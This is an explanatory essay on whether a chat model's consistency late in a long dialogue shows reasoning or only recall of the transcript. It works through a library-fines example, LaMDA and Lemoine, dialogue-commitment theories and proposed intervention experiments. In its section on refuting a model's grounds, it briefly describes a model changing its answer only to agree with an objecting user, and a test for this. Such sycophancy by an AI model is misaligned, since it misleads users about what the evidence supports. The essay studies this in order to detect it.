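# Whether a language model's consistency in a long dialogue shows reasoning or only recall

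## How a chat model comes to refer to its earlier answers

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have adapted for conversation. Late in a long conversation, these systems often refer to their earlier answers and may defend a new answer by citing an old one. People disagree about what this consistency shows. The model may be reasoning from something like a view, or it may only be drawing on its earlier words, which are still in the text it is continuing.

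In an example conversation about running a public library, the assistant says at turn 4 that the library should not charge late fines, because fines keep poor borrowers away. At turn 60, after several other topics, the user asks about charging for damaged books. The assistant begins "As I said earlier" and opposes the charge for the same reason. If a librarian said this at the end of a long meeting, her colleagues would assume that she remembered her earlier remark, still believed it and had applied it to a new case. Whether the same assumptions hold for a language model depends on how the model produced the words.

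### Predicting text, turn by turn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the n tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This drawing step, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers.

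A conversation adds little to this process except turns. The user's message goes onto the end of the text, the model continues with a reply, and the reply stays in the text when the next message arrives. The model receives the whole text so far, called the transcript, each time it answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells programmers that its interface is "stateless" by default, so their software has to send the full history with every request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the transcript for a short time instead. The sentence about late fines is still part of the input at turn 60, as long as the conversation fits within the length that the model can process.

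The model's responses depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which do not change during a chat. A person who argues against late fines may become a little more convinced by doing so, but a model that makes the same argument at turn 4 still has the same weights at turn 60.

Training has two phases, which the philosopher Šekrst (2026) traced in *Who Put the I in AI?* using two families of models whose developers had published the intermediate stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model does not particularly treat text as an exchange between a user and an assistant, and may continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers teach it to answer, first by training it on sample dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and then usually by adjusting it towards the answers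 that human raters prefer. The sample dialogues contain far less text than the pretraining data. Šekrst gives an example of about 0.6 billion tokens, against four trillion in pretraining.

Post-training produces a character, the assistant, and the chat format brings that character out. When Šekrst gave post-trained models their tasks without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is, the models stopped writing most of what training had taught them to write about themselves. These models had at most 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than commercial assistants, so the effect may be weaker in larger systems. Still, the "I" in "As I said earlier" belongs to this character, and it does not always refer to the system that produces the word. When Šekrst asked one post-trained model to write its own diary, the model described a typical human day.

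The word "I" does not prove that the model wrote the earlier answer either. The transcript is text, so a programmer can write an assistant turn by hand and send it with the rest. Text that someone else puts in the model's turn as if the model had written it is called a prefill. Anthropic's instructions expressly allow for earlier assistant turns that Claude did not write. If a programmer had typed in the remark about late fines, the reply at turn 60 could still falsely begin "As I said earlier".

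### Where the answer at turn 60 could come from

The simplest source of a chat model's references to its earlier answers is the text of the transcript. Language models are very good at picking up a pattern in their input and continuing it, or carrying on "in the same vein", as Shanahan and colleagues put it. If the transcript shows an assistant rejecting one charge for the sake of poor borrowers, rejecting the next charge fits the character of that speaker.

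Cached activations are a less visible source. As a model processes text, it computes internal results for each token, and systems commonly store these so that the model can use them later without recomputing them. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model that relied on such reuse. Once the model had processed a conversation and a possible reply, it could rate that reply by processing only a few more tokens. The activations from turn 4 may hold more information than its words show, even if the system has since discarded any hidden reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before it answers).

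The model could also produce the answer without using turn 4. The argument that fines drive away poor readers is common in public debate about libraries, and a model may have learned a tendency to make it. Such a model might oppose a charge for damaged books at turn 60 even if nobody had mentioned late fines. Its two answers would then agree because the same learned tendency produced both. "As I said earlier" would correctly describe the transcript but misleadingly suggest that the model gave the later answer because of the earlier one.

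In practice the transcript and the weights both shape an answer, since the weights determine how the model responds to any transcript. To separate their effects, we would want to know whether the answer at turn 60 would have changed if turn 4 had been different or missing. Reading the conversation cannot show this, because it contains only one version of turn 4 and one sampled reply at turn 60.

A single reply can hide the fact that a model never settled on an answer, as an example from Shanahan and colleagues shows. A user plays twenty questions with a chatbot and asks it to think of an object. A human player would pick one and stick to it, but in their account the chatbot picks nothing. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that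 fits just as well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues add that the problem is easy to fix, for instance by having the model record an object in a monologue that the user does not see.

The library conversation also allows different answers. One sampled reply at turn 60 may oppose the charge for damaged books because charges keep poor borrowers away. Another may support it because a damaged book costs the library money in a way that a late one does not. Both are compatible with what the assistant said about late fines, and both could begin "As I said earlier". A user who sees only one of them may think the assistant already had a position on damaged books, when it had none until it was generating the reply. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models. Post-training may well narrow the range of answers, but one has to measure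 how much it does so in a given case.

### Turing's oral examination

The idea that sustained questioning can tell understanding from repetition is much older than chatbots. Turing (1950) raised it in defence of his imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". Turing replied that examiners already use a version of his game, the viva voce, to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

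He then imagined such an examination for a machine whose sonnet opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The interrogator suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr. Pickwick would surely not mind that comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

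The exchange about Christmas is the hardest part to fake, because the machine has to defend its remark about winter against a counterexample. To do that, it has to work out what the remark covered, not just repeat it. Turing thought that if a machine could give answers as "satisfactory and sustained" as these, Jefferson would not dismiss it as "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to mean something like a machine that plays a recording of a sonnet.

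Turing's dialogue was fictional, and he did not say how long a machine would have to sustain one. Language models also fit his contrast badly. They can answer questions that nobody has put to them before, so they are not recordings. But a human candidate normally has to answer without notes, while a model is given a complete record of the examination with every question.

### LaMDA and the argument from consistency

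In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, reasoned this way about a real system, LaMDA. The NZ Herald reported that he had talked with it for 500 hours over six months. Lemoine wrote that throughout he had found it "incredibly consistent in its communications about what it wants" and about the rights it believed it had as a person. He concluded that it was sentient. According to Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, Google said it had investigated his claims and found them baseless, and it placed him on paid leave for leaking confidential information.

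Nearly all the researchers whose reactions Kahn collected sided with Google. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. The comparison does not answer the argument, because by Lemoine's account LaMDA stayed consistent under questioning, which a gramophone cannot do. A better reply has to explain where that consistency came from.

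LaMDA's design explains much of its consistency. One quality that Thoppilan and colleagues measured was "sensibleness", which required a reply to make sense in context and not contradict anything earlier in the dialogue. Crowdworkers labelled replies from 6,400 dialogues, and a reply counted as sensible if at least three of five workers said it was. The team trained LaMDA to predict these labels for its own candidate replies. After a safety filter, the system chose the candidate with the highest value of 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting). It was therefore likely to choose a candidate that was consistent with LaMDA's earlier replies over one that contradicted them. Google had in effect selected for the consistency that impressed Lemoine, though the version he talked to may have differed in its details.

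Sensibleness can require little. In the same paper, a trivial program scores 70 percent on it by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", replies with too little content to contradict each other.

This explains consistency within one conversation, but Lemoine was talking about hundreds of conversations. A transcript can explain agreement between them only if text carries over from one to the next. Any other agreement may well come from LaMDA's weights, or from Lemoine himself, who may have approached the same subjects in much the same way each time. According to Sightbox's *Silence of the LaMDA*, a secondary account, when someone else asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine's explanation was that the questioner had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it thought she wanted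 a robot. But as Sightbox points out, LaMDA could equally have been giving Lemoine the person he wanted. Six months of conversations with Lemoine alone would not show whether it was.

In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) found LaMDA's reports interesting but too fragile to be compelling. He added that LaMDA's fluent talk about consciousness is much weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the model was trained on a giant body of text in which people discuss the subject. Šekrst extends the point to models that deny being conscious. She found that the standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text she examined but frequent in the small sets of sample dialogues used after pretraining. A model's consistency in repeating this denial across conversations is evidence of its training.

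Consistency is still worth checking because inconsistency is informative. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) treat a basic level of consistency as a requirement for taking a system's reports about itself seriously. If those reports change radically with trivial changes in the question, they lose much of their value as evidence. But reports that contradict each other across contexts could each be true in their own context, and an unreliable report does not show that the system lacks the state in question.

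### Why the transcript weakens the inference

Lemoine's inference usually works on people. Someone who gives the same account for hours, without notes and under questions from several sides, is most likely remembering what she thinks. An invented position is hard to maintain because the speaker must remember everything she has made up and check each new answer against it, and sooner or later she slips. She also knows that others will treat her statements as commitments until she withdraws them, which gives her some reason to say what she means.

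A librarian's consistency is evidence that she meant what she said, because a forgetful or insincere speaker would probably not have managed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a librarian who meant her remark about late fines would apply it to damaged books nine times in ten, and one who made it idly would do so three times in ten. When she does apply it, the odds that she meant it triple. Consistency is weaker evidence that a model has a stable disposition against such charges, one that would show even without turn 4 in the transcript. A model with that disposition might also give the matching answer nine times in ten, but a model without it still has the sentence about late fines in its input and might do so eight times in ten. The matching answer therefore raises the odds of a stable disposition by only an eighth.

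The length of the dialogue also matters less than it seems to. It is impressive when a person refers back to a remark after fifty-five turns on other subjects, because they could easily have forgotten it. A model does not have to remember the remark from one turn to the next, because the system supplies it again each time, though the model may use some parts of a long input better than others.

Šekrst proposes two conditions for accepting a machine's statement about itself as evidence: the statement must be about the machine that produces it, and it must depend on the state it reports. "As I said earlier" meets these conditions reasonably well as a report on the conversation. Unless turn 4 was a prefill, the assistant wrote the earlier sentence, and the reply probably mentions it because it is in the transcript. The phrase also suggests that the assistant still holds the view. The second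 condition is much harder to establish for that claim, because the words in the transcript could have produced the reply without any lasting view.

A model that refers to its earlier answers may still hold the view they express, just as a speaker who reads from notes may believe what she reads. An experimenter can find out more by deleting the model's answer in turn 4 or replacing it with the opposite answer, as an audience could by taking away or altering the speaker's notes.

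## What makes an earlier statement a reason, and how to test for it

Nobody can reason from an earlier statement without recalling it, so evidence of recall is not evidence against reasoning. Suppose an experimenter deletes the remark about late fines from turn 4, and at turn 60 the model no longer opposes a charge for damaged books. This doesn't show that the model had only been reciting, since a librarian who had forgotten her remark about fines couldn't have applied it to damaged books either. It is harder to tell whether a speaker uses the recalled statement as a premise, drawing conclusions from it and giving them up if someone refutes it, or simply repeats it.

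### A record of commitments

In his 1970 book on fallacies, the logician Charles Hamblin described a model of dialogue in which two speakers take turns and each has a commitment store, a list of the statements that the other can hold them to. Walton (2011) sets out the rules in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*. A statement enters a speaker's store when she asserts it, when she agrees to the other speaker's assertion of it, or when it clearly follows from other things she has said or agreed to. She can remove it by saying "No commitment". If the other speaker asks "Why A?", Walton's simplified version of the rules lets her assert A again, withdraw it, or offer another statement B together with "if B, then A". If she has committed herself to both A and its opposite, the other speaker can say "Resolve A", and she has to drop one of them.

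The store does not describe what goes on in anyone's mind. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, notes that a commitment is often a sign of belief but need not be one. He reports that Hamblin thought of the store as a kind of "persona" of a speaker's beliefs, which listeners reconstruct from what she says. A listener could therefore keep a store for a chat model without first deciding whether it believes anything. After turn 4 of the library conversation, the store would contain the claims that the library should not charge late fines and that fines keep poor borrowers away.

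The transcript differs from a commitment store because it also contains questions, quotations, suppositions and claims that the assistant has since withdrawn. The statements that still stand are usually not labelled, so a model that treated its earlier statements as commitments would have to work out from the text each time which ones still stand.

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that an argument cannot progress if speakers can take back anything at any moment. But someone who never retracts, even when faced with cogent arguments, "would hardly qualify as a reasonable discussant". So consistency is good only up to a point, and a model that defended what it said in turn 4 against every objection would be doing badly by this standard.

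Krabbe also distinguishes assertions, which a speaker must defend if asked, from concessions, which the speaker only allows the other side to use. If a user asks "You'd agree that libraries are for everyone?" and the assistant says yes, it has made a concession, so the user can argue from it but cannot fairly demand that the assistant prove it.

One of Krabbe's examples shows what should happen when a reason fails. Peter says the fine skating weather is holding, because John says the almanac says so. Olga asks what good the almanac is, and Peter drops it and points to the weather reports instead. Olga now has no reason to ask whether John is trustworthy, because his word mattered only as part of the argument from the almanac. Under Krabbe's rule, a speaker who withdraws a reason also gives up the reasons that worked together with it and any offered to support it, but can keep the conclusion,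 which may rest on something else. A model whose argument about poor borrowers failed could likewise keep opposing late fines if it had another reason, but it should stop relying on the failed argument in its other answers.

Walton and Krabbe allow for commitments that a speaker has never stated, which they call "dark-side" commitments. Others have to infer these from the speaker's background and conduct, including what she has said outside the dialogue. A tendency that a model learned in training is similar in that an observer cannot find it in the transcript and has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

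### What follows from an assertion

The American philosopher Robert Brandom gives the consequences of a statement a larger role. In his account, asserting something means accepting what follows from it and owing reasons for it. Richter (2020), in *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary*, uses Brandom's example that anyone who claims a figure is rectangular must also accept that it is polygonal. She also becomes responsible for justifying the claim, and a good reason may entitle her to it. The reason does not have to be proof. A red sky in the morning entitles a sailor to say that a storm is probable, but a rising barometer may count against that claim. According to Walton, Brandom makes exceptions for claims such as "I have ten fingers", which a speaker does not have to defend on demand.

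People in a conversation keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to claim. Brandom calls this scorekeeping. It resembles keeping Hamblin's store, but Brandom also uses it to explain meaning. He thinks understanding a claim means knowing what follows from it, what it rules out and what would justify it. Suppose a librarian opposed late fines because they keep poor people away. If she could not see how that reason relates to a charge for damaged books, she would not fully understand it.

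Brandom, in *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, also observes that giving a reason always means making a claim. This makes reasons easier to test than bare verdicts. The verdict "no late fines" has few consequences beyond late fines, but the reason "charges keep poor borrowers away" also applies to reservation fees, replacement cards and printing. If the model gave this reason at turn 4, an experimenter can later ask about any of these charges and see whether the answer takes account of that reason.

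Some conflicts appear only among three or more claims. Brandom's example, which Richter repeats, is that a blackberry can be red or ripe, but not both. Suppose an assistant says at turn 4 that the library should never impose a charge that some borrowers cannot pay. At turn 20 it says that some borrowers cannot pay for a lost book, and at turn 60 that everyone who loses a book should pay for it. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three are not. A model that compared its new answer with each old answer separately would miss the conflict, as would a researcher who tested the statements in pairs.

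### Staying consistent with a falsehood

Logicians in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries commonly held disputations called *obligationes*, in which a speaker had to be consistent with a statement he did not believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes the best-known kind, *positio*, in which an opponent puts forward a statement, the *positum*, and the respondent agrees to uphold it. The opponent then proposes further statements one at a time, and the respondent concedes, denies or doubts each.

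Under Walter Burley's rules, which were standard, the respondent must concede whatever follows from the positum together with his earlier replies, and deny whatever conflicts with them. He answers everything else from his own knowledge. In the encyclopedia's example, the opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. He then proposes that Atlanta lies south of the Mason-Dixon Line, the traditional boundary between the American North and South. The positum does not settle this, so the respondent relies on what he knows and concedes it. He must then concede that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line.

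If the opponent asks the same two questions in the opposite order, the respondent has to give the opposite answers. He first denies that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line, because he knows it does not. The positum and this denial together imply that Atlanta does not lie south of the line either, so he must deny something he knows to be true.

The respondent recalls his earlier answers and reasons correctly from them without contradicting them, but he does not believe the statement he is upholding. A model that drew the right conclusions from turn 4 could be doing the same. Its answers would show that it can reason from the statement, but not that it has a view about library charges.

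Burley's rules also let the opponent make the respondent concede almost any statement. Suppose the opponent posits p, which is possible but which the respondent knows to be false. The opponent then proposes "not-p or q". The respondent has to concede this, either because it follows from p or because he knows that not-p is true. Since p and "not-p or q" together imply q, he must then concede q. This works for any q compatible with p. The user in a long conversation also chooses the order of the questions, so if a model always built on its earlier answers, the user could lead it to conclusions it would never have reached if asked directly.

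In the 1330s Roger Swyneshed proposed a different rule, under which the positum counts but earlier replies do not. The order of the questions then makes no difference, and the respondent has much less to keep track of. But he may have to concede statements that cannot all be true. If the positum is "you are in Rome or you are running", a respondent sitting in Oxford concedes it, then concedes that he is not in Rome, and then that he is not running. A model that considered each question afresh might likewise contradict itself occasionally, without being any less thoughtful than one that kept to its record.

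### Considering the question instead of the record

People usually find out what they think about a question by considering the question itself, rather than by looking up what they have said. In an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war has to consider the same facts as if she had been asked whether there will be one. The philosopher Richard Moran describes the question "do you believe p?" as "transparent" to the question "is p true?", because a person normally answers the first by considering the second.

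Moran does not think that logic guarantees this. A person can also look for evidence of her own beliefs, as she would for someone else's. She might conclude from her behaviour that she resents her brother, although she can see nothing to resent. She then attributes resentment to herself without endorsing it. More evidence about herself would make her more certain that she feels it, but would not let her speak for the feeling as her own.

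A user at turn 60 might ask the assistant whether it still thinks libraries should not charge late fines. If the assistant replies "Yes, I said so earlier", it treats this as a question about what it said. It would answer in the way Moran describes if it considered borrowers, budgets and overdue books.

People also rely on their records. Sorgiovanni's *The Role of Memory in Agential Self-Knowledge* uses "agentialism" for the view that we come to know our own minds by reasoning about the question itself. But most people keep most of their beliefs long after forgetting the reasons, and they would make little progress if they had to reopen every settled matter. A librarian who thought hard about fines last year can sincerely say that she opposes them without going through the arguments again. Her answer comes from memory, but it is still responsive to reasons if she would reconsider when given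 good cause. It seems fair to let a model rely on turn 4 in the same way when nothing has changed, so the informative cases are those in which something has changed.

### Whether a model can undertake a commitment

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that language models make moves in conversation without undertaking commitments. Starting from Brandom, it holds that a speaker can undertake a commitment only within a practice whose participants assess each other. Others in the practice can challenge and sanction her, and she bears the consequences if she loses her entitlement. People interpret, check and act on a model's statements, but they do all the assessing and carry all the responsibility. If a library's assistant misinforms a borrower about charges, for example, the library has to put it right.

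Fenoglio holds that a more capable model would still have no commitments, even if it reported reliably on its own internal states, because the criterion concerns a speaker's position among others, not what it can do. No behaviour could satisfy this criterion, which Fenoglio says is deliberate. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that position.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, are more optimistic about applying Brandom's theory to language models. They argue that the theory suits these models because it explains meaning through norms and inferences, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the models have mental states. They treat the human preferences that guide post-training as a source of norms. They also acknowledge significant tensions between Brandom's philosophy and the numerical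 way models process language.

Post-training does attach consequences to bad statements. For example, crowdworkers marked LaMDA's contradictions as not sensible. This answers only part of Fenoglio's objection, because the model does not judge the raters in return, and training adjusts the weights without holding the assistant in any particular conversation accountable.

The best reply is that much of what Fenoglio says about responsibility is right, but it does not settle how a model uses its earlier statements. Whether anyone can hold a model responsible for turn 4 depends on social arrangements. An experiment can investigate whether the model uses turn 4 as a premise at turn 60, because that depends on how the later answer would change if turn 4 or the evidence for it changed. The two questions are also separate for people. Burley's respondent reasons from his claims about Atlanta during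 the exercise, though he does not have to answer for them afterwards. And since Fenoglio's criterion leaves out behaviour, it does not distinguish a model that drops its refuted claims from one that keeps repeating them. Hamblin's thinner notion is enough for testing, because a listener can enter the model's statement in a store and check later answers against it.

### Four explanations of a consistent answer

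At least four things could explain why a model's later answer agrees with its earlier one. In copying, the model repeats the earlier answer because it is in the transcript, without reconsidering the question. In anchoring, the model does reconsider the question, but the visible answer makes the same answer more likely, much as an asking price can affect a buyer's offer. If the model has a stable disposition to give that answer, it would do so even if the earlier answer were not in the transcript. If the model uses the earlier statement as a premise, it draws new conclusions from it and drops them if someone refutes the statement.

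These explanations can be true together. A model may have a stable disposition to say that charges deter poor people, and then use that claim as a premise when someone asks about damaged books. It may also reason from turn 4 when a question is easy, but only be biased towards agreeing with turn 4 when a question is hard.

The wording of a reply is a poor guide to which explanation is right, because phrases like "as I said earlier" and "therefore" fit all four. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 225 argumentative texts by human experts, human non-experts and language models. Phrases that sounded uncertain without identifying any real uncertainty were twice as frequent in the models' texts. The texts were essays, not dialogues, but the result suggests that a model can produce the language of careful thought without the grounds that normally accompany it.

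Experiments that change the conversation are more informative, because the explanations predict different results for them. Researchers have already run some that hide or swap a model's earlier answers. The table gives the predictions for cases in which only one explanation applies.

| Intervention | Copying | Anchoring | Stable disposition | Use as a premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the earlier answer | Agreement falls to chance, unless other text suggests the answer | Agreement falls to the rate the model reaches unaided | Agreement stays high | Conclusions that rested on it become less likely |
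| Swap it for the opposite answer | Repeats the new answer | Shifts towards the new answer, most on close questions | Keeps its usual answer | Draws the consequences of the new answer, or disputes it |
| Attribute it to someone else | Repeats it less, if the model copies only from its own turns | Pull may weaken | No change | Uses it if it accepts it, whoever said it |
| Pose a new case it bears on | Repeats the old verdict or wording, even where the reason does not apply | Leans towards the old verdict | Answers as it would have done without the earlier statement | Follows the reason, even to the opposite verdict |
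| Refute its ground | Repeats the answer | Gives way, but less readily than if it had not answered before | Keeps the answer, perhaps with another reason | Withdraws what rested on the ground and keeps what has other support |
| Start a fresh conversation | No effect of the earlier answer | No effect of the earlier answer | Same answer | No effect unless someone supplies the statement again |

### The interventions in the library conversation

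To hide the earlier answer, the experimenter removes the remark about late fines and any later turn that mentions it, since the model could recover the remark from there. She then asks about late fines again. If the model still opposes them nearly every time, copying and anchoring cannot explain why its answers agree with the remark. If it opposes them less often, she learns less, because the model could have been copying the remark, anchoring on it or using it as a premise.

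A well-chosen swap can distinguish using a statement as a premise from copying it or anchoring on it. Suppose the new turn 4 supports late fines because they get books back on the shelves for the next reader. A model that copies or anchors will tend to support the charge for damaged books too, because its earlier turn supported a charge. A model that uses turn 4 as a premise should treat it as little support for the new charge, because charging for a damaged book does not bring a usable copy back any sooner. A model with a stable disposition against charges will oppose both, even if that contradicts turn 4.

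The results are harder to interpret when the remark is moved into the user's message and attributed to a colleague. A claim has the same implications whoever makes it, but the person who made it is the one expected to defend it. If the remark affects the model less when it comes from a colleague, the model may be treating only its own assertions as commitments. It may equally be continuing the assistant's text and giving less weight to the user's.

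The charge for damaged books is a weak test, because all four explanations could lead the model to oppose it. In a better test, the model's earlier verdict and its earlier reason would lead to different answers. For example, the user could ask whether the library should charge companies to hire its meeting room in the evening. A model that copies or relies on its earlier verdict will tend to oppose this because it is also a charge. But the charge would not keep poor borrowers away, and it could pay for abolishing late fines, so a model that reasons from what it said at turn 4 has no reason to object and may have a reason to support it.

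The user could try to refute the ground by reporting that twenty branches stopped charging fines and that poor borrowers came no more often than before. If the model had been using "fines keep poor borrowers away" as a premise, it should now give up that argument or show what is wrong with the evidence. Its answer about damaged books should weaken too, even if the user mentions only late fines. As in Krabbe's skating example, the model may still oppose fines for another reason. But if it replaces every reason it loses and never changes its verdict, the reasons it states are probably not why it holds that verdict.

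A model might also change its answer only to agree with a user who has objected, which is a form of sycophancy. The experimenter can check for this by giving a bad objection, such as that the user's uncle never minded paying a fine. A model that responds to evidence should change its answer after the report from the branches but not after the remark about the uncle.

A new conversation removes every influence of the old one. In a medieval disputation, the opponent ended the exercise by saying *cedat tempus*, "time is up", and a respondent who had been upholding the claim that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania could go back to denying it. If a model upheld a prefilled remark for sixty turns but never says anything like it in a new conversation, it was probably much like the respondent, upholding the remark only for the length of the exchange.

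### How much agreement is worth

The table's predictions are tendencies, so a single result rarely rules out an explanation. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The probabilities in the calculations below are invented.

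When a model can see the transcript, its agreement with an earlier answer is weak evidence about whether it is copying or has a stable disposition. Suppose an experimenter repeats a yes-or-no question, and a model that copies gives the same answer with probability 0.95, while a model with a stable disposition does so with probability 0.90. Each agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, which very slightly favours copying. Even ten agreements on independent questions would give a ratio of only about 0.58.

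When the earlier answer is hidden, a model that had been copying it can no longer do so, and gives the same answer with probability 0.50. A model with a disposition still gives it with probability 0.90. Each agreement now gives a ratio of 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8 in favour of a disposition, and ten independent agreements give 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. Someone who had thought copying ten times as likely as a disposition should now think a disposition about 36 times as likely as copying.

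A model with this disposition would agree on all ten items only about 35 percent of the time, so the test does not require perfect agreement. A disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, so nine agreements and one disagreement still favour a disposition by about 40 to 1.

The figure of 357 depends heavily on the items being independent. Ten rewordings of the question about late fines might amount to little more than one item, with a combined ratio close to 1.8. The questions must also be neutral. If their wording led even a model without the disposition to give the matching answer 80 percent of the time, each agreement would have a ratio of only 1.125, and ten would give about 3.2.

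Even a ratio of 357 would not show that the model reasons. One model might have learned fixed answers to ten questions about library policy, while another works out each answer from what it accepts about borrowers and budgets. If both give the same answer with probability 0.90 when the earlier one is hidden, each agreement gives a ratio of exactly 1 between the two models, and more agreements leave it at 1. The hidden-answer test can show that an answer does not depend on the earlier one being visible, but not what the answer does depend on.

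To tell these models apart, the experimenter has to change the reasons. Suppose she gives each model a good objection to its ground in one run and a bad objection in another. A model that uses the ground as a premise withdraws with probability 0.8 after the good objection and 0.2 after the bad one. A model with a fixed answer withdraws with probability 0.2 after either, and a sycophantic model with probability 0.8 after either. The probability of withdrawing after the good objection and holding firm after the bad one is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the model that uses the ground as a premise, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the model with a fixed answer and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the sycophantic model. Observing this pattern once therefore favours use as a premise over either alternative by 4 to 1, and observing it in five independent pairs of runs would favour it by 1,024 to 1.

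## What a model still has of its earlier answer at the next turn

At turn 60 of the library conversation, the words of turn 4 are still in the model's input, and the model can recompute whatever it computed when it first processed them. It may no longer have the hidden reasoning that came before those words. It has also lost any choice it didn't write down, unless it would make the same choice again.

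### How the model looks back

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers and connects one part of the text with another in a step called attention. Each layer contains many attention heads, small components that search the earlier text in different ways. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers. The query roughly specifies what information would be useful at that point, the key what information the token can supply, and the value the information itself. The head compares the newest token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token so far, and gives token i the weight

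aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the key. It then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. When the model has just written "As I said earlier, charges", some heads will probably put a lot of weight on the sentence about late fines. This brings information about poor borrowers to the point where the model is choosing its next word.

Some attention heads specialise in copying. Suppose turn 4 contains the words "keep poor borrowers away", and at turn 60 the model has just written "keep poor". A head in an early layer adds information to each token about the token before it. A head in a later layer can then attend to the token that followed "poor" in turn 4, and make "borrowers" more likely to come next. Researchers call these later heads induction heads, and some of them also match passages that are similar but not identical.

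Induction heads show how a model could copy its earlier answer. But attention to that answer doesn't show that the model is copying, because a model that reasons from the answer also has to attend to it.

Systems usually cache activations as keys and values, which carry more information than the words do. The activations at "borrowers" depend on all the text before it, so they may encode that the assistant was speaking, that the subject was fines and that this clause gave a reason. They may also encode things the model never wrote, since there is some evidence that models select a topic before writing about it.

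Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the keys and values depend only on the tokens so far and the fixed weights. The cache is therefore not a memory separate from the text. The only random step is drawing each token, and the drawn token becomes part of the text. If the system deletes the cache, the same model can recompute the same activations from the same tokens, apart from small rounding differences.

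So comparing the model to a speaker who reads from notes slightly understates what it still has of its earlier answer. A model that processes its old answer again goes through the same internal states as before, provided that its input still contains everything that preceded the answer, whereas a person who reads last year's diary does not return to the state of mind in which she wrote it.

But those states do not include a choice the model had not yet made. Suppose that just before its answer in turn 4, the model gave a 60 percent probability to opposing late fines and 40 percent to supporting them. When it processes the text again, it arrives at the same probabilities, and only the words of the answer show which position was sampled.

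### Hidden reasoning that systems keep or drop

Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer. A model can use this text later only if the system includes it in the input again, and for some time systems usually left it out. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) described a system that discarded reasoning tokens after each turn and carried only the visible text forward. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described this practice when it recommended GPT-5.5.

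The default has since changed at all three of the largest American developers. OpenAI now includes available reasoning from earlier turns by default for its GPT-5.6 models, but not for older models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Anthropic keeps reasoning from all earlier turns for Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 on, Sonnet models from Sonnet 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models. For older models, it removes the reasoning even if the programmer sends it back. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, Gemini 3.5 Flash is the first Gemini model to use reasoning from all previous turns, provided the programmer returns it with the history.

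These are settings for programmers, who can override them, and a product built on the same models may behave differently. Anthropic tells Claude.ai users that the product handles the reasoning for them, but does not explain there how long the product keeps that reasoning.

Kept reasoning can still disappear when the model changes partway through a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that each Claude model can read the reasoning of only some other models. If a user switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, Opus answers without Fable's reasoning. The same happens when one model refuses a request and the system passes it to another. OpenAI similarly lets models reuse reasoning only within one family.

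Suppose the user asks "Why did you say that?" about an earlier answer on late fines. If the system has kept the reasoning, the model can reread what it wrote before it answered. If not, the model must work from the question and its answer, including any reasons it gave there, and infer the rest. The reply may sound the same in both cases.

Dropping the reasoning also changes the activations the model recomputes for its earlier answer. When the model first wrote the answer, it computed each word's activations with the reasoning in its context. Without the reasoning, it computes them as if the answer came right after the user's question. A system could in principle keep the old activations and drop only the text of the reasoning, but Kocakir and Ugurdag explain that providers reuse cached activations only when the new input starts with exactly the same tokens as the old one.

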